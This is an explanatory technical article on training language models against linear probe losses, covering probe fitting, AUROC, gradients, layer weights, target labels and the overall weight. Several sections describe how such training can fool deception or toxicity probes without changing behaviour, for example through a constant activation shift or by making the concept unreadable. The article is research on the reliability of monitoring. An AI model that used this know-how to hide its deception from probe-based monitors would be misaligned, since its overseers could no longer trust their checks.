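# Training a language model on linear probe losses, and how the objective can be gamed

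## Hidden activations, linear probes and auxiliary losses

Training on a linear probe loss means fine-tuning a language model with part of the training signal taken from the model's internal state instead of the text it writes. A linear probe is a small classifier that estimates from this internal state whether a concept such as deception or toxicity is present. Researchers first built probes as measurement tools. If a developer adds a probe's output to the training objective, training changes the model until the probe gives the desired result. The developer hopes the model's behaviour will change too, but it may not, because the probe is an imperfect proxy for the behaviour and training can change the probe's output without changing the behaviour.

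### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then uses the output vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token. The numbers that determine these computations are the model's weights. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains that training sets these weights by repeatedly correcting the model when it predicts wrongly.

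In the transformer, the standard design for large language models, each token has a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream at any depth as the sum of the token's original vector and everything the earlier layers have added. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. What one layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer removes it, so a concept that the model computes at layer 10 may still be readable at layer 20. A hidden activation is the vector for one token at one layer, and a probe takes it as input.

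Attention passes information between tokens by copying material from one token's stream into another's. In models that generate text from left to right, the computation at a token can use only that token and earlier ones. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this in the 2025 draft of their transformer chapter with the unfinished sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". The activation at "it" may carry traces of both the chicken and the road, since the sentence could go on to say that the chicken was too tired or that the road was too wide. The last token of a text is the only position that can draw on the whole text, which makes it a natural place for a probe. But attention moves only some information forward, so a given fact may not have reached that position.

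Layers take their input from the residual stream by forming weighted sums of its entries (setting aside a normalising step), so a concept that a linear probe can pick out is also in a form that later layers could use. A single entry need not mean anything by itself. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A probe fitted before the rotation would then measure the wrong direction.

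### Fitting a probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the tool for image-recognition networks. They fitted a separate linear classifier to the features at each layer and measured how well it could predict what the picture showed. For a language model the procedure is much the same. A researcher gathers texts, labels each one (say 1 for deceptive and 0 for honest), runs the model on them and stores the hidden activation $h$ at a chosen layer and token. The probe consists of a vector of weights $w$ and an offset $b$, and it computes

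$$s = w \cdot h + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}.$$

The number $s$ is the probe score. The second formula, the sigmoid, converts the score into a probability $p$ that the label is 1. Logistic regression chooses $w$ and $b$ to make the true labels as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy, which is $-\log p$ for an example with label 1 and $-\log(1-p)$ for one with label 0. This problem is convex, as Alain and Bengio note, so fitting cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

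Suppose a probe is trained on two examples whose activations have two entries each: a deceptive one at (2, 1) and an honest one at (0, 1). It starts with $w = (0, 0)$ and $b = 0$, so it gives both examples a probability of 0.5 of being deceptive. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the weights is $(p - y)\,h$ for each example, where the label $y$ is 1 for deceptive and 0 for honest. This is (−1, −0.5) for the deceptive example and (0, 0.5) for the honest one, which sum to (−1, 0). Subtracting the sum from the weights, with a step size of 1, gives $w = (1, 0)$. The offset stays at zero because the two errors cancel. The deceptive example now has a score of 2 and a probability of 0.88, while the honest one is still at 0.5. A second step gives roughly $w = (1.24, -0.38)$ and $b = -0.38$, and the probabilities become 0.85 and 0.32. The positive weight on the first entry separates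 the two examples. A new activation at (1.5, 1) would get a score of about 1.1 and a probability of 0.75.

Real probes work the same way but use more numbers. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, gave toxic internet comments to Gemma-3-1B, a small open model, and had it generate replies of up to 64 tokens. They scored each reply with a separate toxicity classifier and labelled it toxic if the score was 0.5 or more. They then averaged each layer's activations over the tokens of the reply, fitted each probe on 500 examples, and chose layer 20 because probes did best there on validation data. Because the labels come from a classifier, the probe can inherit that classifier's mistakes.

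Some researchers use the sigmoid only to fit the probe. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a probe for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and then removed the sigmoid. The raw probe score is positive for sycophantic answers, negative for others, and can exceed 1.

### AUROC and the two error rates

A probe classifies a response by comparing its score to a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of positive cases (here, deceptive responses) that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of negative cases that do. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds as the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. It equals the chance that a random positive case scores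 above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Suppose three deceptive responses score 3, 2 and 0.5, and three honest ones score 1, 0 and −1. There are nine ways to pair a deceptive response with an honest one, and the deceptive response scores higher in eight of them, so the AUROC is 0.89. A threshold of 1.5 gives a true positive rate of two thirds and no false positives. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 catches all three deceptive responses but also flags one of the three honest ones. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 5 to every score would leave it at 0.89, but a threshold of 1.5 would then flag all six responses.

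*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) reports AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for deception probes on its test sets, which include cases where a model deliberately underperforms in safety evaluations. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate on ordinary chat, the probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses. These results are strong, but their practical value depends on how rare deception is. If one response in a thousand were deceptive, then among 100,000 responses such a probe would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and flag about 1,000 honest ones, so roughly nine alarms in ten would be false. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider current performance too weak for a robust defence.

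The probe may partly be detecting content related to deception, rather than deception itself. The accompanying post, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, suggests this because the probe fires far less on responses that have nothing to do with deception. An honest answer in a conversation about lying could then score high. A good AUROC on one collection of test sets cannot rule this out, because AUROC depends on which negative examples the test sets include.

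### Decoding a concept and using it

Even a probe that detects exactly the right concept shows only that a weighted sum of the activation's entries can recover it. The model may not use that information. Belinkov (2021), in the review *Probing Classifiers*, treats this as a main limitation of the method, because researchers train the probe after the model and for a different task, and nothing in the procedure connects the probe's success to the model's own predictions.

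Alain and Bengio's original work on probes showed that a linear classifier can decode information that a network isn't using. They attached probes to a network for recognising handwritten digits before training, while its weights were still random. The probes' error rate fell from 8% before the random layers to 2% after them, even though the network had learned nothing about digits and could not have been using the information to recognise them.

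Belinkov describes several controls for this problem. Hewitt and Liang fitted probes to randomly assigned labels, which a probe can only get right by memorising, and compared the accuracy with that on the real labels. They found that linear probes tend to show a large difference and more complex probes a small one, which is one argument for keeping probes linear. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested more directly whether models use the properties that probes detect. They trained models on data in which every example had the same value of some linguistic property, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the models' representations.

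Other researchers intervened on the activations. Giulianelli and colleagues took a probe for whether a verb should be singular or plural and used its gradients to adjust a language model's activations. The model got better at examples designed to test agreement, and its general word prediction hardly changed, so they concluded that the probe had found something the model uses. Elazar and colleagues instead removed properties such as parts of speech by repeatedly fitting linear probes and deleting the directions they found. Properties that probes could read very well sometimes mattered little for the model's predictions. The two findings seem compatible, although Belinkov presents them as contrary, because a model can use some decodable features and ignore others. A probe's accuracy doesn't show which kind it has found, so finding out requires intervening on the probe's direction. This is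 a serious gap for anyone who plans to train on a probe, since pushing activations along a direction the model ignores may leave its behaviour unchanged.

### From measurement to training signal

Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers and took care that the measurement never affected the network. Near the end of the paper, they wondered what would happen if one trained a model to make certain layers *less* useful to linear classifiers, which would mean "feeding a strange kind of signal back to the model". Developers now use signals from probes to train models, and a few standard terms are enough to describe how.

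A loss is a number that measures how far a model is from meeting its training objective. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then adjusts all the weights by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The two steps in the toy example above were gradient descent on a probe with three adjustable numbers, whereas a language model can have billions.

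An auxiliary loss is an extra loss that a developer adds to the main one, usually multiplied by a number that sets its importance. For example, Inception v3, one of the image networks in Alain and Bengio's experiments, has a side branch with its own classifier that contributes to training and can be discarded afterwards. A probe loss penalizes the distance between a probe's output and a chosen target label. A developer can add it to the main loss in the same way, for one layer or as a weighted sum over several.

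In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer and receives a numerical score called the reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. When the reward reflects human judgement, it usually comes from a reward model, a second network trained on people's preferences between answers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls reward models proxies for the true objective.

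Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the variant Wehner and Fritz use in their experiments, does this without a separate reward model.

A KL penalty is a loss term that grows as the trained model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually a copy from before the training. Its formula does not include hidden activations. If the reference gives two possible next words 0.5 each and the trained model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the penalty for that word is a coefficient times $0.8\ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2\ln(0.2/0.5) \approx 0.19$.

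A signal from inside the model is useful because the text can lack the information the trainer needs. Honesty is the usual example. A person rating answers they cannot check will see a fluent, confident reply whether or not the model internally represents it as false. Papadatos and Freedman suggest that training on human feedback even worsens sycophancy, because raters often prefer answers that agree with them. Wehner and Fritz argue that a lie-detecting probe could supply the information that ratings miss, with its score used as a penalty during training.

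Training on a probe loss is subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. The AUROCs of 0.96 and above for deception were measured on a model whose weights were not being adjusted to the probe, as they are at every step of gradient descent on a probe loss.

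## The weighted sum of probe losses and its gradient

Gradient descent lowers a single number, so a developer who wants to train on probes at several layers has to combine their losses into one. The simplest way is a weighted sum, added to the loss the model would have had anyway:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\lambda\sum_{l}\alpha_l\,\mathrm{CE}\big(\sigma(s_l),\,c_l\big),\qquad s_l=w_l\cdot h_l(\theta)+b_l.$$

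Here $\theta$ denotes the model's trainable weights, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss, such as next-token cross-entropy on a set of good answers. The sum runs over the layers that have a probe, and $h_l$ is the hidden activation of the text's last token at layer $l$. That layer's probe has weights $w_l$, offset $b_l$ and probe score $s_l$, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. The target label $c_l$ is 0 if the developer wants the probe to classify the concept as absent and 1 if present. CE is the same cross-entropy used to fit a probe, $-c\log p-(1-c)\log(1-p)$, but with the target label in place of the true one. The layer weight $\alpha_l$ sets the weight of layer $l$'s probe loss relative to the other layers', and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the combined probe losses relative to the task loss.

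Only $\theta$ changes during training. The developer first fits the probes while the model stays fixed, and chooses $c_l$, $\alpha_l$ and $\lambda$ in advance. Gradients still pass through a frozen probe. The training software computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation and propagates it back into the model, without updating $w_l$ or $b_l$. Alain and Bengio did the reverse, training the probe and blocking its gradient from the network.

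Researchers have published each part of this set-up separately. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) fits a logistic probe to the last token of a sentence, usually a punctuation mark. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of detecting sabotage, fits one linear probe at each of six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the way through the model. Neither paper trains the model on the probe losses. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) is a closer match. It uses probes at 16 layers (20 to 35) to train Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model, to be more honest. Its objective has no task loss, but it has a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its original answers on harmless requests. It also scores every token of the answer, not just the last, and uses a different loss shape. It multiplies the KL penalty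 by 16 and leaves the probe losses unmultiplied, which sets the same balance as a $\lambda$ of 1/16.

### The gradient on one activation

Take a single probe and ask how its loss changes as its score rises. The derivative of $\sigma(s)$ is $\sigma(s)(1-\sigma(s))$, so most of the terms cancel:

$$\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathrm{CE}(\sigma(s),c)=-c\,(1-\sigma(s))+(1-c)\,\sigma(s)=\sigma(s)-c.$$

The score is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, so its own gradient with respect to $h_l$ is just $w_l$. Multiplying the two and including the layer weight gives the gradient of layer $l$'s probe loss:

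$$\alpha_l\,\big(\sigma(s_l)-c_l\big)\,w_l.$$

The full objective multiplies this term by $\lambda$. The gradient points along the probe's direction $w_l$, and its length depends on how far the probe's probability $\sigma(s_l)$ is from the target $c_l$. Gradient descent moves the opposite way. If the target is 0, the gap $\sigma(s_l)-c_l$ is always positive, so every step pushes the activation along $-w_l$.

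The gradient of a probe's loss with respect to the activation is the error times the probe's weights, so training the language model on this loss moves the activations along the probe's weight vector. Fitting the probe instead uses the gradient with respect to its weights, which is the error times the activation, so it moves the weights along the activations.

The text affects only the length of this gradient, not its direction. If a harmful answer and a harmless one have the same target, training pushes their activations in the same direction, and pushes the harmful one harder if the probe gives it a higher score. Libon and colleagues saw this when they trained against a frozen probe for harmfulness. The average scores of harmful and harmless answers fell together, and the activations of both moved along $-w$.

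The length of $w_l$ also affects how much the score moves. If training could move the activation directly with step size $\eta$, the score would change by $-\eta\,\alpha_l(\sigma(s_l)-c_l)\lVert w_l\rVert^2$. Doubling the length of $w_l$ would therefore quadruple the change in score for the same error, so two layers with equal layer weights may not have equal influence. The size of the activations matters too, because both *Telling FIBS* and Libon and colleagues divide each layer's activations by a fixed number, their root-mean-square length on a sample of texts, before applying the probe. The gradient on the original activation is divided by the same number, so with equal probe weights, a layer with activations ten times as large gets a gradient one tenth the size.

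### From the activation back to the weights

Training cannot set an activation directly. It can only change the weights that produce it, and the chain rule says by how much:

$$\nabla_\theta\sum_l\alpha_l\,\mathrm{CE}(\sigma(s_l),c_l)=\sum_l\alpha_l\big(\sigma(s_l)-c_l\big)\,J_l^{\top}w_l.$$

$J_l$ is a table of how much each entry of $h_l$ would change if each model weight increased slightly on its own. A weight gets a large update if it strongly affects $h_l$ along the probe's direction, and no update if it has no effect in that direction.

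A weight in a layer above the probe has no effect on $h_l$, so it gets no gradient from the probe loss. In one of their harmfulness experiments, Libon and colleagues trained small add-on weights in all 32 layers of Llama 3 8B but put the probe at layer 19. Only the KL penalty trained the add-ons in the later layers. Those layers still receive a changed activation as input, so the model's answers can change. But the probe loss doesn't train them to respond to that activation in any particular way, and an ordinary task loss could train them to produce the old answer from it.

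The gradient also reaches earlier tokens, because attention makes the loss at the last token depend on how the model processed them in the layers below the probe. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, separate the gradient of a loss at one position into parts for that position and for each earlier one, and then train models with the earlier parts removed. In one test, they gave small transformers a sequence of random numbers, where the right output at each position was sometimes the current number and sometimes a sum of sines of the ten previous numbers. Computing the sine of the current number is useless at that position but helps at later ones. When the sum was the right output 30% of the time, normally trained models learned to compute the sines in advance and had an error of 0.003. Models trained without the gradient to earlier positions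 had an error of 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 they would get by always answering zero.

So a loss at one token can train a model to compute something at earlier tokens purely for later use. Wu and colleagues found little of this in small language models trained on ordinary text, and more in one with 2.8 billion weights. They studied next-token prediction, so we can't infer from their results how much of it training on a probe loss would produce. A transformer also uses the same weights at every position, so an update that lowers the last token's probe score can change activations at every other token.

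Picking a token is a discrete choice with no gradient, so backpropagation stops at the text. The text is a fixed input to the probe loss, even if the model wrote it a moment earlier. The loss directly trains how the model represents that text, and any change in what the model goes on to write is a side effect of the weight changes.

When there are several probes, earlier layers receive gradients from more of them. With probes at layers 10, 20 and 30, the parameters in layers 1 to 10 affect all three scores and receive the sum of three gradients. Those in layers 11 to 20 receive two, those in layers 21 to 30 receive one, and those in higher layers receive none. The probes therefore affect early layers more than the layer weights in the loss suggest, unless their gradients point in different directions and partly cancel.

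### A worked example

Suppose three probes, at an early, a middle and a late layer, score the last token of an answer at 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0. The concept is dishonesty, so the target is 0 for all three. The layer weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and $\lambda$ is 1.

| Probe | Score | Probability | Loss | Layer weight | Weighted loss | Gradient on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2.0 | 0.881 | 2.127 | 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.176 |
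| Middle | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.974 | 0.5 | 0.487 | 0.311 |
| Late | −1.0 | 0.269 | 0.313 | 0.3 | 0.094 | 0.081 |

The weighted losses add up to 1.006. The early probe assigns the highest probability that the answer is dishonest and has by far the largest loss, but the middle probe gets the largest gradient because of its layer weight. The late probe already classifies the answer as honest but still gets a gradient of magnitude 0.081.

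The effect of one step depends on which weights can move. If training could adjust the three activations separately, each score would fall by its own gradient, to 1.824, 0.189 and −1.081, and the sum of weighted losses would drop from 1.006 to 0.878. Here each $w_l$ has length 1 and the step size is 1, which is far larger than in practice but makes the effect visible.

In a real model, the activations that the three probes read depend on shared weights. Suppose the only trainable part is a constant vector that an early layer, below all three probes, adds to the residual stream of every token. The vector stays in the stream, so all three probes read it. If the probes share the same direction and the later layers' outputs don't change, the gradient on this vector is the sum of the three probes' gradients and has length 0.568. One step lowers every score by 0.568, to 1.432, −0.068 and −1.568.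 The middle probe now classifies the answer as honest, and the sum of weighted losses is 0.716. This loss is lower than with three separate adjustments because the gradient from each probe also lowers the other two scores.

This update adds the same vector to the layer's output for every text, whether the answer is honest or dishonest. It still lowers the objective, because no term rewards distinguishing the two. A real model has billions of other weights to adjust, and the probes at different layers won't have exactly the same direction. Even so, a constant shift is among the easiest changes for gradient descent to find, because the gradients from all the texts with the same target add up.

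### Other loss shapes

Cross-entropy is one of several ways to turn a probe score into a loss. Libon and colleagues use a hinge loss, which for a target of 0 is $\max(0,\,1+s)$. It falls in a straight line as the score falls, reaches zero at a score of −1, and stays there. Wehner and Fritz, in their toxicity experiments, instead add the probe's probability itself to the task loss, with $\lambda=1$. The gradient of that penalty on the score is $\sigma(s)(1-\sigma(s))$. The three shapes push with very different force at the same score:

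| Score | Cross-entropy | Hinge | Probability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.993 | 1 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 1 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 1 | 0.235 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 0 | 0.197 |
| −5 | 0.007 | 0 | 0.007 |

The cross-entropy gradient is largest for the answers that the probe flags most confidently. It shrinks after the score crosses the boundary at 0 but never reaches zero, so a long training run can keep lowering scores that were already fine. The hinge loss has zero gradient once the score reaches its margin. In the worked example, it would give the early and middle probes gradients of 0.2 and 0.5, and the late probe, whose score is exactly −1, a gradient of zero.

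The probability penalty pushes hardest at the boundary, and the push fades in both directions. This seems a real drawback, because an answer with a score of 5 is a clear case of the unwanted concept but gets about as little push as one with a score of −5. A larger $\lambda$ would help, but it would multiply the push on borderline cases by the same factor. A developer could also penalise the raw probe score, which pushes equally hard at every score, but that loss can fall without limit.

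Libon and colleagues chose the hinge loss so that safe tokens would contribute no gradient. When they repeated the harmfulness training on Mistral 7B with cross-entropy, they got a very similar trade-off between harmfulness and general ability. They think this is probably because cross-entropy's gradient on safe tokens is too small to matter. But they kept refitting the probes as the model changed. The choice of loss might matter more with a frozen probe, because the scores can then drift far past the boundary.

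### Deep supervision, updated probes and steering

The weighted sum predates its use with language-model probes. *Deeply-Supervised Nets* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2014) gave each hidden layer of an image-recognition network its own classifier, and trained the network on the final layer's loss plus a weighted sum of the hidden classifiers' losses. This is called deep supervision. *A Comprehensive Review on Deep Supervision* (2022) defines it as adding supervision at hidden layers to improve the performance of the whole network, so a network with several losses only at its final layer doesn't qualify.

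The two objectives have nearly the same formula, but Lee and colleagues trained the classifiers together with the network and used the true label of each picture. This rules out the constant shift from the worked example, so the layer has to separate the classes to reach a low loss. A shift that lowers the score of pictures labelled 0 also lowers the score of pictures labelled 1, which raises the loss on them. A classifier that is still learning can also cancel the shift by changing its offset.

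Training the model and probes jointly would be useless if every text had the same target. Each probe could meet a target of 0 by lowering its offset $b_l$, without any change to the model. A developer who wants the model to change therefore has to freeze the probes, at least while updating the model.

Lee and colleagues also tried to keep the hidden classifiers from dominating training. They used a squared hinge loss and dropped a layer's term once it fell below a threshold, so that the final layer's loss would guide the end of training. They considered whether features that suit a hidden classifier might harm the final prediction, and found no such harm, as their networks achieved the best results of the time on four image benchmarks.

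In language models, though, losses on earlier layers can make the last layer less accurate. In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the next token from every layer, so that a model could stop early on easy words and save computation. Their loss weights add up to 1 and grow steeply with depth, because prediction is easier from later layers. Applying the loss at all layers in every step slowed training and reduced the last layer's accuracy, so they applied it to only some layers at a time. *BitSkip* (2025) gives earlier layers more weight, and in its 12-layer model the first layer counts 12 times as much as the last. *Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a milder result from Bae and colleagues, who ran a nine-layer block of a Gemma model twice and put a loss after each pass. A larger weight on the first pass improved that pass's predictions and,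 within a moderate range, largely preserved the final ones.

These losses all train the model to predict the correct next token, but they can still interfere with each other. A probe loss trains the model toward something the task loss doesn't, so I expect the risk of interference to be at least as large when a developer adds probe losses at many layers or uses a high $\lambda$.

In one version of their method, Libon and colleagues alternate between updating the model against fixed probes and refitting the probes on the model's new activations. The gradient at each step is still $\alpha_l(\sigma(s_l)-c_l)w_l$, or its hinge equivalent, but $w_l$ changes with each refit. By the end of some runs, the probe had turned about 90 degrees from its starting direction. The refitting uses true labels, so the probe is trained to classify harmful answers as harmful while the model is trained to make the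 probe classify them as harmless. In deep supervision, by contrast, the classifier and the network lower the same loss. A constant shift helps the model little here, because the next refit moves the boundary to match.

Activation steering edits the activations while the model generates text and leaves the weights unchanged. Libon and colleagues tested two kinds at layer 19 of Mistral 7B. The first takes the difference between the average activations of benign and harmful answers and adds a multiple of it to the residual stream. The second, SafeFlow, uses several classifiers to define a safe region, and when an activation falls outside, it runs 100 steps of gradient descent on the activation to bring it back. This is close to the first calculation in the worked example, where each activation moved separately. Steering can correct each token differently, but it has to be applied every time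 the model runs. Training on a probe loss has to find one set of weights that lowers the scores across all the training texts, and the change stays in the model afterwards.

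## Choosing the target labels, the layer weights and the token position

To train on a weighted sum of probe losses, the developer has to choose the target labels $c_l$, the layer weights $\alpha_l$, the overall weight $\lambda$, and the token whose activation the probes read. The target labels probably matter most, because they determine what the model has to do to reach a low loss.

### Three kinds of target label

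Suppose a frozen toxicity probe gives a toxic answer a score of 2.0 and a harmless answer a score of −1.5, which correspond to probabilities of 0.88 and 0.18. The developer could set the target to 0 ("absent") for both answers, use each answer's true label, or set the target to 0.5 for both. The table shows one gradient step of size 1 for each choice. As in the earlier worked example, the probe's weights have length 1 and training can move each activation separately.

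| Target | Gradient, toxic | Gradient, harmless | New scores | Gap between scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for both | 0.88 | 0.18 | 1.12 and −1.68 | 2.80 |
| True label | −0.12 | 0.18 | 2.12 and −1.68 | 3.80 |
| 0.5 for both | 0.38 | −0.32 | 1.62 and −1.18 | 2.80 |

With a target of 0 for every text, the toxic answer's loss can fall only if the model learns to represent toxic text in a way that the probe classifies as harmless. The target therefore rewards a model equally whether the concept is absent or unreadable. A constant shift in the scores can also meet the target easily. If training lowered every score by 6, the two answers would score −4.0 and −7.5, and both losses would be below 0.02. The gap would still be 3.5, so the same probe with a lower threshold would separate toxic from harmless text as well as before.

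Wehner and Fritz used a penalty of this kind. They trained only on toxic comments, so the language-modelling loss trained the model to predict each comment while the penalty pushed the same comment's activations towards "not toxic". They believe that training lowered the probe's scores but left toxic and non-toxic examples in much the same order, as a constant shift would.

Using the true label rules out this shortcut, as it does in deep supervision. It raises the toxic answer's score and lowers the harmless one's, so the concept becomes easier to read. But this loss doesn't make toxic answers less likely. A model could write as many as before and reach a very low loss by representing them clearly as toxic. True labels are more useful for keeping a probe accurate while another part of the objective changes the behaviour. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training has a similar effect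 when a probe picks the chosen and rejected answers. To prefer one answer over the other, the model has to tell them apart, which may preserve the features the probe reads.

With a target of 0.5, the loss is lowest at a score of 0, where the probe gives the answer a 50% probability of being toxic. On the first step, this target closes the gap between the toxic and harmless answers' scores as fast as a target of 0 does, because any target shared by both answers cancels out of the difference between their gradients. But shifting both scores by a constant can't reach the minimum loss of 0.69. The best shift would put the scores at 1.75 and −1.75, with an average loss of 1.04. To reach the minimum, the model has to remove the difference between toxic and harmless text along the probe's direction.

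Training against linear probes may not erase the concept they detect. Wehner and Fritz fitted ten toxicity probes to different samples of the same data and compared their directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity was only 0.25, so quite different directions can classify toxicity, and a model could remove one and keep the others. Full erasure could also be harmful, since a model that no longer represents toxicity may be worse at avoiding it.

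### Weighting the layers

The simplest choice is to put all the weight on one layer. Researchers usually pick it by fitting a probe at every layer and comparing the probes on held-out data. Papadatos and Freedman found test accuracy above 90% at every layer from 12 to 25. They chose layer 16, where accuracy was 94% and the probe also gave sycophantic answers higher scores on a set of political questions it had not been trained on. The second check is important because when so many layers have similar accuracy, accuracy alone gives little reason to choose one over its neighbours.

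Weighting several layers equally protects against choosing a bad layer and makes the objective harder to satisfy by changing a single layer. But a poor probe then counts as much as a good one. Weighting by validation accuracy fixes this only if the developer first subtracts the accuracy of guessing. Suppose three probes have accuracies of 0.70, 0.90 and 0.80, and guessing would score 0.5. Weights proportional to accuracy would be 0.29, 0.38 and 0.33, which are nearly equal. Subtracting 0.5 from each accuracy first gives weights of 0.22, 0.44 and 0.33.

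A developer could also let the probe learn the weighting. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) concatenates the activations from several layers and fits a single probe to them to detect harmful exchanges. This probe's score adds up a contribution from each layer, so if it were used as a training loss, a large fall at one layer could make up for no change at the others, whereas with a weighted sum of separate losses, each layer's score has to fall.

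### Early, middle and late layers

The best layer for reading a concept depends on the concept. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) fitted probes at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Deception was most readable at layer 12, sycophancy at layer 19, and high-stakes situations, where a model's response could have serious real-world consequences, at layer 20. They suggest that more complex concepts take more layers to compute. For example, a sycophancy probe has to combine the reply's stance with whether the user's claim was true.

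The best layer also varies between models and studies. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) chose layer 31 of 80 (39% of the way up) in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Bajwa and Poesio used the same training dataset for their high-stakes probe but chose a layer 63% of the way up. A developer can't safely copy a layer number, or even a relative depth, from another model.

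Bajwa and Poesio also added a direction to the activations at different layers and measured how far this moved the model towards answering yes when asked whether a transcript showed the behaviour. The most effective layers were 11 to 15 for deception but 6 to 10 for the other two behaviours, nine or ten layers before the best layer for probing. This counts against choosing layers by probe accuracy alone when the aim is to change the model. The evidence is limited, though, because the same interventions mostly had little effect on the text the model wrote.

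A probe loss at an early layer trains few weights, and the model may not have computed the concept by that depth. Many later layers process the changed activation, so the change has more chances to affect the answer, but those layers also have more chances to recompute the concept from other information. A probe loss at a late layer trains nearly all of the weights, but few layers remain to use the changed activation. Activations near the output are also closely tied to the choice of the next word, so the probe may partly be detecting the wording. Middle layers are a reasonable default because probes are often accurate there and there are layers both before and after the probe.

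### Activation size and probe norm

Most researchers standardise activations before fitting a probe, subtracting each entry's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They do this because probe fitting usually penalises large weights. Suppose one entry of the activation differs by 0.1 between toxic and harmless texts and another differs by 10, and both are equally reliable. To produce a score difference of 4, the probe needs a weight of 40 on the small entry or 0.4 on the large one. The penalty grows with the square of the weight, so it is 10,000 times larger for the small entry. After standardising, the two penalties are equal. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, calls the step essential because without it a probe's accuracy reflects the scale of the activations more than what a probe can decode from them.

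Standardising makes accuracies comparable across layers, but it does not equalise the layers' influence on training. Suppose toxic and harmless activations differ by 1 along the probe's direction at layer 10 and by 10 at layer 30, with standard deviations of 1 and 10. After standardising, both probes have weights of length 4. But applied to the original activations, the layer 30 probe has weights of length 0.4, because standardising divides the activations by 10. If both scores are 2.0 and the target is 0, the gradients on the original activations have lengths 3.52 at layer 10 and 0.35 at layer 30. A layer below both probes that adds a vector to the residual stream would receive ten times as much gradient from the layer 10 probe as from the layer 30 probe, even if the two losses were weighted equally.

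To balance the probe losses, the developer could give layer 30 ten times the layer weight. In a real model, the ratio also depends on how the layers in between transform the change, so it is safer to measure the gradient of each probe loss with respect to the shared weights and set the layer weights from those gradients.

The means and standard deviations are normally frozen with the probe. Recomputing the means from current activations would subtract any constant shift and close that shortcut, but each text's score would then depend on the other texts in the batch.

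### The overall weight

The overall weight $\lambda$ sets how much task performance the developer will give up for lower probe losses. The probe losses have no effect if $\lambda$ is too small and can dominate training if it is too large. *Improving Large Language Models with Concept-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports the second problem with a different kind of auxiliary loss, which comes from several extra prediction heads that developers discard after training. The extra losses were larger than the main loss, and models tended to reduce them at its expense. The paper addresses this with one coefficient that scales all the extra losses and another that changes their weight during training.

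Papadatos and Freedman chose $\lambda$ by comparing spreads. They subtract $\lambda$ times the probe score $S$ from the score $R$ that a reward model gives an answer. To calibrate $\lambda$, they generated 32 comments on each of a set of poems and computed the standard deviation of $R$ and of $S$ across each poem's comments. They then set

$$\lambda = 0.75\times\frac{\text{average standard deviation of }R}{\text{average standard deviation of }S}.$$

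The factor is below 1 so that the original reward counts for more than the probe. The rule uses spread because only differences between answers to the same prompt affect which answer ranks highest, so adding 10 to every probe score would not change the ranking.

Suppose three poems have standard deviations of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 for the reward and 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 for the probe score. The averages are 1.0 and 2.5, so $\lambda$ is 0.3. Suppose also that a flattering comment has a reward of 1.8 and a probe score of 2, and a frank one has a reward of 1.0 and a probe score of −2. The combined scores are 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2 for the flattering comment and 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6 for the frank one, so the frank comment scores higher. If the flattering comment's reward had been higher by 1.5 instead of 0.8, the flattering comment would have scored higher overall, because the difference in probe scores shifts the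 comparison by only 1.2.

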